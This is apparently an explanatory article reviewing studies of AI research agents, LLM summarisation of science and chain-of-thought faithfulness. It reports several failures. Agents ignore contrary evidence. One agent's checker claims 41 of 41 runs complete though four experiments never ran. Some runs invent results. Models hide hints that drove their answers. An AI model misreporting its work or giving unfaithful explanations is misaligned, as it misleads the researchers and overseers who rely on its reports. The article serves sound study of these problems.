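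This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they probably aren't. Statements in one report share a dataset, the same cleaning and the same running summary of earlier findings, so one bad step can make several of them wrong. If errors cluster like this, the chance that all five statements are correct is higher, reaching 79.4% in the extreme case where they are always all right or all wrong. The average number of errors is the same either way. Each discovery in a Kosmos report comes with about 25 claims, so at this error rate about five would be wrong, and someone has to check the claims to find them.

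The count dates from November 2025. In *How We Built Kosmos*, White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) call the version from that time "legacy Kosmos". Its replacement writes its own code and discusses the approach with the user as it works. They give no accuracy figure for the replacement.

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three radiation biology hypotheses from the older version of Kosmos, independently of the company. They compared each result with results from randomly chosen genes. The first hypothesis, which Kosmos had presented as an interesting discovery, was that cells with more active DNA-damage genes before irradiation would react more strongly through p53, a protein that switches on protective genes in damaged cells. The data covered only four types of cell, and the rank correlation was −0.40, the opposite direction from the one predicted. Four items in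 random order give a correlation at least that far from zero 75% of the time, and random sets of five genes did so 75.6% of the time.

The second hypothesis was that two genes predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. A third of random genes did at least as well as one of them, but only 0.4% did as well as the other, CDO1. The third hypothesis was a 12-gene signature for relapse after treatment of prostate cancer. It ranked patients better than 98% of random signatures did, but the difference in risk between patients was not unusual. Nusrat and Nusrat counted one discovery as well supported, one as uncertain and one as false. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate a success rate, and because Nusrat and Nusrat reused the data that Kosmos had analysed, even the CDO1 result needs to be tested on new cells.

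### The A-Lab and the X-ray patterns

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had trouble with automated interpretation before research agents were common. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described its first long run, in which robots tried 355 recipes in 17 days and software judged from X-ray scans whether each attempt had worked. The original abstract, which the literature service QxMD reproduces, reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

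Atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from neighbouring layers reinforce each other only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law, nλ = 2d sin θ, where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and n is a whole number. A scan of a powder is therefore a curve with peaks at certain angles. The positions of the peaks give the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where.

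To identify a powder, software starts from a candidate structure and calculates the pattern that it should produce. It then adjusts the distances, the peak widths, the background and the share of any other compounds until the calculated curve lies as close as possible to the measured one. Crystallographers call this Rietveld refinement. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

R = √[ Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ wᵢyᵢ² ]

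where yᵢ is the number of X-rays counted at angle i, ŷᵢ is the calculated number, and the weight wᵢ is usually 1/yᵢ.

A low R can hide a wrong structure. Suppose the candidate structure has two metals in strict alternation, but in the real powder they are mixed at random over the same positions. The main peaks match, but the ordered structure should also give a few weak extra peaks, and their absence may be the only sign that it is wrong. If a scan has 1.3 million counts in total and a background of 400 at each angle, and the ordered structure predicts one extra peak 100 counts high and five angles wide, the peak's absence adds 5 × 100²/400 = 125 to the top of the fraction. With these weights, the bottom is the total count. If all the other mismatches gave an R of 10%, the missing peak raises it to only 10.05%. A program that goes by R alone will accept the fit, but a crystallographer who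 looks at those five angles will see that the peak is missing, because random variation there is only about 20 counts.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that automated Rietveld analysis was not yet reliable and that the predictions had neglected disorder. The disordered version of a predicted compound is often already known.

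In a 2026 correction in *Nature*, Szymanski and colleagues addressed concerns about whether the structures had been identified correctly and whether they were new. According to Briefly's *Author correction*, a summary of the notice, they checked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes (the original abstract had counted 41). They called the other four inconclusive and removed them from the total, and reviewers checked the new analysis. "Novel" now means new to the laboratory's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. In the paper's title, "inorganic materials" has replaced "novel materials".

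According to the researchers' recheck, the software had identified nine in ten products correctly. This doesn't support the paper's famous claim to have made new compounds, because a correctly identified compound may already have been known.

### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

A research agent chooses its own experiments, so it can also fail by running the right one and ignoring the result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this in more than 25,000 runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B across eight areas of chemistry, materials science and physics. In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a limited sample of an unknown solution by adding reagents, testing flames and watching for solids to form. In another, it had to work out a hidden network of resistors from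 measurements between pairs of points.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each step in a sample of runs as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a change of belief and so on. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives the sample size as 619 runs. On a subset of 25 runs, the labels agreed with human ones about 96% of the time. In 68% of the runs, the agent collected evidence but didn't use it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised its belief because of a contrary result in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

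The 68% is the share of runs in which the agent neglected at least one result, not the share of results that agents neglected. The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's first idea. Neglect was most common, at 82%, in routine work such as setting up a simulation, where the agents scored best, so neglecting a result does not always lead to a wrong answer. It was less common, at 60%, in tasks where the agent had to discover something hidden, but it probably did more harm there. In those tasks, the chance that four repeated runs would all succeed was below 10%.

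All three models date from 2025 or earlier. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, some of them newer, on simulated organisms. Each organism had 20 invented genes, three external signals, three visible traits and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Each model could raise, lower or block any gene and see what happened. It then had to name the fault and then restore the healthy traits.

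Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but named the right fault in only 55% of them. A model can restore an organism without finding the fault because changing a gene further down the network can compensate for it. Across all 60 organisms, the published rates work out to 32 correct diagnoses for Opus 4.6 and 4 for GPT-4o. This suggests a good deal of progress, though not with every new model, since GPT-5.1 made only 9 correct diagnoses and the older GPT-4.1 made 17.

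Because the researchers had built the organisms, they could calculate which experiments would distinguish the true fault from other possible faults. In 91% of the sessions where such an experiment existed, the agent ran at least one before giving its diagnosis, and it usually went on to run many more. Only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis. One agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways, and all three results fitted the true fault and contradicted its suspicion. It ran 14 more experiments and still diagnosed G008 as the fault, though it then cured the organism.

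Gogleva and colleagues traced the failure by giving the models complete records of past sessions. When the researchers also supplied the two rival explanations and what each predicted for every experiment, the models chose the correct one 88–100% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51–74% when the models had to work out the predictions themselves. So the models could find and interpret the decisive result in a long record, but they were much worse at deducing what each explanation implied.

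Prior knowledge is a second cause, and stronger models have more of it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells. They made altered copies of each dataset, some with the crucial evidence removed and some with it reversed. In one run, an agent was asked which gene marks the cells that line blood vessels. It found that PECAM1, the textbook answer, was missing from the data, but still answered PECAM1 because it was the only option left.

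Agents running on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Zhang and Li then gave credit only if the agent answered correctly on the original data, changed its answer or added a warning when the evidence was removed, and switched its answer when the evidence pointed the other way. By that standard, accuracy was 41%. Claude Sonnet 5, which got every original question right, scored 31%, while the smaller and older Haiku 4.5 scored 56%. With so few agents and questions, that order could be due to chance.

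Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict with the data, so reasonable suspicion of a dataset that contradicts well-known biology doesn't seem to explain them. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could read the data well enough when they had no remembered answer to fall back on. Their reliance on remembered answers is worrying for research, because real discoveries often contradict accepted knowledge.

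Similar lapses occur in longer projects. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports a manual reading of 64 submissions from nine agents on open research problems. Some agents accepted results despite evidence against them, or took a limited check as proof that the whole task was done. In one case, the agent's own checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four of the planned experiments had never been scheduled.

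Researchers disagree about whether better software around the model can fix this. Ríos-García and colleagues think software alone can't. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of surrounding software for 1.5%. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) takes the other approach, using a protocol that requires the agent to assign each hypothesis a probability and link every change in that probability to a particular result. Without the protocol, the agents in that study gathered evidence but never explicitly revised a belief. The protocol produces revisions that a reader can follow, which is useful even though an agent can still revise in the wrong direction.

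### Many agents, one dataset

Two analysts can disagree without either making a mistake. In a 2018 experiment, 29 human teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave the football data and two other datasets to agents running on four language models, in nearly 5,000 runs. For each dataset, every agent had the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results or a missing margin of error. The results of the remaining runs still varied, and on a question about television news and political views, they differed even in the direction of the effect.

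The agents' instructions strongly affected their conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to keep trying analyses until something supported it. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher in the second group, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect alone. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four models being audited. It rejected 57% of the runs under the pushiest instructions and 23% under neutral ones, but the instructions still affected the conclusions of the runs it approved. A reader who sees only the final report cannot tell which instructions the agent received.

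Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, traced such disagreements to particular choices. They gave 150 agents, running on two Claude models, ten years of trading records for a large American share fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. For trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. One choice, whether to measure volume in shares or dollars, explained 95% of the variation. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates lay within 0.25 points of each other. Both groups had read the data correctly but answered different questions. If the price of a share rises by 10% and people trade the same number of shares, dollar volume rises by 10% and share volume doesn't change.

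Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on every report, but the spread hardly changed. It shrank sharply when they showed each agent the five top-rated reports, though they attributed this mostly to imitation. In trial runs where the agents weren't strictly separated, some had even found and copied each other's output.

Agreement between agents is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because the agents in this study tried a narrower range of methods than human teams had. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, found that 12 models from four providers also gave hypotheses that were close in meaning. They suspect that training models to produce the answers people prefer makes their answers more alike.

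Papers written by humans are also an imperfect standard for comparison. Gao and Xiao had AI agents try reasonable alternative analyses in ten published studies. The agents reproduced every original estimate, but five of the papers included explicit claims of robustness that their own data did not support.

### Test scores and what they leave out

Developers usually measure data analysis with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with known answers. BixBench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has 205 questions about biological datasets and checks whether an AI agent's conclusion matches that of scientists. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (September 2026), in which developers test their own system, reports a score of 82.4%, 7.3 percentage points ahead of the next best system.

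Scores are lower when the agent has to do the whole analysis. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 tasks built from published biology papers. For each task, the agent receives the raw data, the research objective and instructions on method, and has to produce outputs such as tables of genes whose activity differs between groups. A program compares each of the 138 outputs with the published one and passes it if it is close enough to preserve the main biological meaning. A model's score is the percentage of outputs that pass, averaged across tasks. The best of 13 models scored 48% in August, and by mid-October the top score on the leaderboard (Edison Scientific, *BixBench3*, 2026) was 52.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

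Some outputs failed for reasons other than misreading the data. Some runs stopped early or repeated a step that didn't work, and Claude Opus 5 lost points on three tasks because it put results in the wrong format. Scores were much lower on large datasets, averaging 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data and 0.36 on smaller ones. The length of the analysis had a less regular effect, with outputs one step from the raw data passing 30% of the time, those two steps away 44%, and those three or more steps away 24%. The difficulty of the individual outputs must also matter, because the rate would have fallen at each step if errors simply multiplied along the chain.

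*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) leaves more of the judgement to the agent. Its 129 problems use simulated genetic data that may contain errors, and the agent has to make 3 to 13 linked statistical decisions with little guidance. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, solved 31.5% of them, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16%. Models often spotted a problem in the data but failed to act on it, much as the agents in the evidence studies did. The three benchmarks use different tasks and marking rules, so the fall from 82% to 52% to 32% is only a rough guide to how much harder the work becomes when the agent has more to decide.

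Koch and colleagues note that their test does not measure whether an agent can choose a worthwhile question or analysis. The test also inherits any mistakes in the original papers, so an agent could lose marks for correcting one. A deeper problem, according to Zhang and Li, is that two agents can produce the same steps and the same answer on one dataset even though only one of them would have changed its answer if the data had been different. A grader who sees only that one run from each agent cannot tell them apart. Bisht and colleagues point out that most benchmarks also lack feedback from physical experiments.

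## What is lost when a complex result is put simply?

An agent can interpret the data correctly and still tell its user too little to judge the result. A simple statement of a result tends to leave out the scope of the finding, the size of the effect, the uncertainty, how much the answer depends on the method, and competing interpretations of the same data.

Here is an invented example. An analysis of a new treatment finds "12% faster recovery, 95% interval 1 to 23%, in male mice, significant in one of three analyses". In the plain-language report this becomes "the treatment speeds recovery". (The 95% interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. A result usually counts as significant if a treatment that did nothing would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time.)

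| Kind of information | In the full result | What an expert could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Male mice | Does it work in females, or in people? |
| Size of effect | 12% | Is a gain of 12% worth the side effects? |
| Uncertainty | 1 to 23% | How many more mice would it take to rule out an effect too small to matter? |
| Dependence on method | Significant in one of three analyses | How did the analyses differ, and which had the researchers planned in advance? |
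| Rival readings | An interval that almost reaches zero, and two analyses without a significant result | Could chance, or the choice of analysis, explain the difference? |

An expert who has only the short version can still ask "in which animals?" or "by how much?", because those questions apply to any treatment. But the expert wouldn't think to ask how the three analyses differed without knowing there were three.

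An expert can also use the numbers to judge the strength of the evidence, which "the treatment speeds recovery" alone doesn't allow. Suppose untreated mice take 20 days to recover and "12% faster" means 12% less time. Treated mice then take 17.6 days on average, though the true figure could plausibly be between 15.4 and 19.8. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so one standard error is 11/1.96 = 5.6 percentage points. The estimate is therefore 12/5.6 = 2.1 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers ran three analyses, and a strict correction for this would lower the threshold to 0.05/3, or about 0.017, which the result doesn't meet. A second expert might reply that the correction is too harsh for three analyses of the same mice.

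Even the long version leaves out the estimates from two of the three analyses. Its interval excludes zero, so it presumably comes from the one significant analysis. "Significant in one of three analyses" could mean that the other two gave 10% and 11% with slightly wider intervals, in which case all three more or less agree. It could also mean that they gave −3% and 0%, in which case the finding depends on the choice of method.

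### Summaries that widen the claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models leave out the limits on a finding's scope when they summarize it. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3.3, DeepSeek and three versions of Claude. Of these, 4,300 were of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were of 100 full-length medical articles.

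Two researchers read every original and every summary. They coded a text's conclusions as generalised if they found at least one of three features:

- a generic, which describes a whole category without a word such as "many" or a number ("parental warmth is protective")
- the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study
- a recommendation to act, such as "CBT should be recommended" for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder

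All other conclusions counted as restricted. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the original coding.

One study concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at either of two weekly doses, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index.

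The researchers tried several prompts, including a simple request for a summary and one that added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many texts had generalised conclusions for the 100 medical abstracts.

| Source of text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
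| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table except Claude more likely to generalise conclusions. Across the whole study, it roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of something and then cannot stop, but did not test this. A third request, to take a deep breath and work step by step, made no significant difference overall.

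Summaries from six of the ten models were generalised significantly more often than the abstracts. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three versions of Claude. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries when only 20 of the abstracts were generalised, a difference that narrowly missed the threshold for significance, so these results do not show that Claude models kept the scope intact.

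For the full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts write for other experts. These did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70) in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean "five times as likely", as news reports tend to put it. If 25% of the human summaries were generalised, about 62% of the models' summaries would be, or two and a half times as many. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate than *Journal Watch* does, so the models might have looked better in a comparison with press releases.

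Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that whether a broader statement is a mistake depends on what the summary is for. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original text and did not judge whether the evidence would have supported a broader claim. They found generalised conclusions in 54% of the 200 original abstracts, so scientists write this way too. Some of the changes they counted are slight, such as when a study found that coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. That change would hardly mislead a cardiologist, while the missing details about dulaglutide could affect a prescription, but each counts as one overgeneralisation. The coding also ignores effect sizes and intervals, so "The treatment sped recovery in male mice" would pass even though it leaves out the 12%, the interval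 and the two other analyses.

### Newer models

All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier. The closest test of newer models measured changes in certainty rather than scope. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 one-sentence scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. People often disagree about this, but the judge model's answers were closer to the average human judgment than a typical individual's were.

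Among the larger models, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of 46% of the findings in the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 70%. Journalists' versions differed in certainty 24% of the time, though the journalists may have had other aims and more context. Gemini raised the certainty of half the findings and Claude of nearly a third. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, so a reader who assumes every AI summary exaggerates certainty would misread many of GPT-5.4's.

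Belem and colleagues also tested remedies on five mostly smaller models. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty cut the share of altered findings from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty was the one that evened out increases and decreases in certainty. Since a general request for accuracy had backfired in the earlier study, users probably do better to name the information they want kept. The two studies differ on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. At the lowest temperature, Peters and Chin-Yee found much less overgeneralisation, while Belem and colleagues found more distortion of certainty.

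Repeated rewriting matters for research agents such as Kosmos because they plan from summaries of their own earlier work. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

Other tests of recent models have had more mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers to 75 questions about cancer research papers with experts' answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not distort or invent anything, but GPT-5 left something out in 67 of the 75 answers, and Gemini in 68. Checking such an answer line by line will not reveal what is missing.

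Sometimes a model's verdict leaves out a limitation that its explanation mentions. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes a case in which GPT-5 was asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy use their arms. GPT-5 wrote that there were no randomised trials and only observational data, but it still answered "yes". The correct answer was "no evidence".

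In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked readers to compare human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. The readers found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but rated GPT-5.4's and Claude's more coherent.

*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 did about as well as experts at condensing a clinical consensus on knee rehabilitation into 300 words. The specialists who wrote the consensus had probably done much of the condensing already, so it was probably easier to condense than a fresh set of results.

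Information can also disappear before anyone asks for a summary. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. Models could be removing caution from drafts, though researchers' own habits may also have changed. Having fewer of these words isn't always a loss. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found them less common in two journals, possibly because mathematical results don't need them.

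### Does easy reading make people overconfident?

Simple wording may affect how readers judge a claim even when it leaves nothing out. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which non-experts read arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. Judging the claims properly took the same medical knowledge in both cases, but readers of the easy version agreed with the claims more, felt surer of their own judgement and were less inclined to consult an expert.

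In 2017 Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster reported a similar result with articles written for the public and for experts. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes their suggestion that simplified accounts give readers the impression of "a fairly complete picture". According to The Psychologist, the proposed mechanism is that jargon reminds people that a subject is complicated, while easy text makes them feel they have already mastered it.

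Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* criticised the study for having only 73 participants and a moderate effect, in a field where many findings have failed to replicate. That was a fair objection to one experiment, but several others have since found similar results. In a 2025 study at the University of Cologne, people who watched simpler video summaries of research understood the science better, found it more credible and were more confident in their ability to evaluate the research. The paper on that study, *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, reviews about a decade of such work and describes the same pattern in non-experts' trust in a text and confidence in their own judgement.

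All of these experiments tested non-experts, so they don't show whether a biochemist becomes overconfident after reading a plain account of a result in biochemistry. An expert can check the text against what they already know, which might protect against overconfidence, but that knowledge might also make it easy to fill gaps in the text with assumptions.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) did test experts, but on a different question. The researchers showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a bare generic ("statins reduce the risk…"), in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek answered the same questions.

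Psychologists read the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 points, and biomedical researchers did so by 0.48 points. Both groups also found them less credible than laypeople did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek read them more broadly than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a significant finding of medium size, 64% of the human participants chose "this study suggests that" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic most often.

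So specialists seem to discount sweeping claims. The study did not measure whether they discounted them by the right amount, or how confident they were in their judgement. Discounting a claim also does little to make up for the missing details. A pharmacologist who reads "the treatment speeds recovery" may suspect that the claim is too broad, but can't tell from the sentence that the researchers tested only male mice.

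### The case for plain language

Technical writing has risks too. Many papers are harder to read than their subject requires. Nichol Furey, a mathematical physicist at Humboldt University of Berlin, told Malone that authors in mathematics and physics "often write in ways that are overly opaque", and that AI systems write with their audience in mind, which human authors often don't do. Obscure writing can hide weak arguments as well as strong ones, and readers can't object to an argument they don't understand.

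In the Münster findings, jargon made readers less confident, but it can reduce confidence in true claims as well as false ones. It helps no one when a reader doubts a true result because the paper is badly written.

Plain wording can also modestly improve understanding. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read either an original text or a version that a language model had simplified. The 31 texts came from fields including biomedicine, law and aerospace, and the researchers designed the system to lose as little information as possible. Readers of the simplified texts answered 3.9 percentage points more of the comprehension questions correctly and found the reading easier. The gain in correct answers remained when they could not look back at the text.

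The invented mouse result can be put in plain words without losing what matters: "In male mice, the treatment cut recovery time by about an eighth, but the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to nearly a quarter. Only one of three ways of analysing the data gave a clear result, so this may be chance." A reader can follow this without knowing statistics, and it has enough detail for an expert to start asking questions. But it is about ten times as long as "the treatment speeds recovery", and much of the pressure to drop details comes from the wish to be brief.

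Writers may also worry that a more careful statement will sound weak. In the study by Peters and colleagues, participants found conclusions in the past tense narrower than generics but slightly more credible. Hedged conclusions lost some credibility, and many participants complained in written comments that "might" was too vague to be useful. Stating the exact limits of a finding may therefore reduce credibility less than adding a vague "might".

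Experts need plain accounts too, because they are laypeople outside their own field. A particle physicist is little more likely than anyone else to follow a paper on nucleotide salvage, and many projects now combine several specialities. In the study of generics, experts from fields other than psychology and biomedicine did not differ significantly from laypeople in how they read the conclusions, although those groups were too small for a firm conclusion. Without a plain account, such readers would often not read about the result at all. People running a research agent also need plain accounts, because they don't have time to read all the code behind its report.

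A rough account can also get a reader started. In *Generative AI in SciComm* (2026), Apeksha Srivastava, a doctoral student in science communication, describes how ChatGPT's comparison of a black hole to a powerful vacuum cleaner caught the interest of a 12-year-old cousin. The comparison is wrong in an important way, because if a black hole of the same mass replaced the Sun, the Earth would stay in its orbit rather than be sucked in. A child who goes on to read more will find that out, but an engineer who relied on the comparison to calculate a spacecraft's path would get the path wrong.

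### Summaries with a way back

How much harm an omission does depends largely on whether the reader can recover what is missing. A reader who doubts "speeds recovery" can check the mice, the interval and all three analyses if the summary leads back to them. If nobody kept the full analysis, or the reader has no practical way to reach it, the same words are all the reader has.

Linking each claim in a summary to its source helps, but the links need to include failed analyses as well as successful ones. Suppose "the treatment speeds recovery" links only to the one significant analysis. A reader who follows the link finds real data, working code and a p-value of 0.03, and is reassured without seeing the two analyses that would have raised doubts.

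Researchers at TIB, Germany's national library of science and technology, have built a tool that lets users go from a claim in a paper to the data behind it. As idw's *Can AI help researchers explore scientific findings?* explains, a user picks a finding and asks about it in ordinary language, for example how two groups in the dataset compare. A language model turns the question into a database query, and the software runs it on the data and returns a table, sometimes with a chart. With the mouse data, a user could ask whether the old mice recovered as fast as the young ones, even if the original paper never mentioned age.

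Linking each question to the dataset for one finding eliminated the errors caused by the model using the wrong data. Even so, the main version of the tool answered only about 62–67% of questions correctly. It displays the query along with the answer, so a user who can read database queries may notice that the model has, say, compared the wrong groups. Other users have to trust the table, which is another simplified result.

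## Does an AI's explanation show how it reached its answer?

A database query shows a user what the software calculated, but not why a language model chose that calculation or interpreted the result as it did. The user may ask the model to explain, but the way a model produces text doesn't guarantee that its explanation will match the computation behind the answer. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, though an unfaithful one can be just as clear and sound just as reasonable.

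### Notes, summaries and explanations on request

Users may see three kinds of text that look like a record of the model's reasoning. Before answering, many models write working notes, which researchers call a chain of thought. These notes become part of the model's input, so they can affect the answer. Many products show a summary of the notes instead, which can drop details. If the user then asks "why did you conclude that?", the model writes a new explanation, which comes too late to have influenced the answer.

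Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can usually read the notes in full. Access to the notes of leading commercial models is more restricted. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. They urge the companies to give raw notes to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers, and could cite only limited sharing so far. An ordinary scientist presumably gets only a summary, or an explanation on request. The companies have reasons to withhold the notes, because competitors could train their own models on them and the notes sometimes contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out.

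The raw notes can also be hard to read. When OpenAI published extracts from the notes of some misbehaving agents, it put "plain-language interpretations" beside them, presumably because the originals were hard to follow.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 Anthropic published a study that traced the internal signals in a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One set of signals produced a total of about 92. Another set used only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determined that the total ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

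When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, Claude said it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. That method is correct, but Claude had used a different one. This is probably because it learned to describe addition from text written by people, who carry the 1, while training on sums rewarded any internal method that gave the right total.

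In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other language models, all mid-sized, represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a bedspring. A number's distance along the helix reflects its size, and its angle around the helix reflects its place in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits from 0 to 9. The models appear to add two numbers by combining their angles, much as one adds hours on a clock.

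These findings are about sums that a model does without writing out its steps. If Claude had written out the carrying before answering, those steps might well have been part of the calculation.

### Planted hints

Tracing a model's internal signals is slow and requires access to them, so most tests of faithfulness use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

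Anthropic used this method in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The notes that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a note's length is not evidence that it is complete.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, say, C. Another was that the model had chosen C itself in an earlier conversation, and a third was that C came from unauthorised access to the answer key. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the notes acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models acknowledged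 the stolen answer key 79% of the time, the professor 54% and their own supposed earlier answer 36%.

Most of the difference between the new average and Anthropic's much lower figures may come from the method. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study and 75% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge accepted more as an acknowledgement, and the developer may have updated the model. Scoring also changed the results within Young's study. The rate for the professor hint was 97% under a cruder procedure that counted any mention of the professor, and 54% when the notes had to rely on the professor's opinion.

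Young also compared the notes with the final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the notes mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its notes and in none of its answers. Anyone who reads only the answers therefore misses most of the mentions, though Young did not test the summaries that commercial products show.

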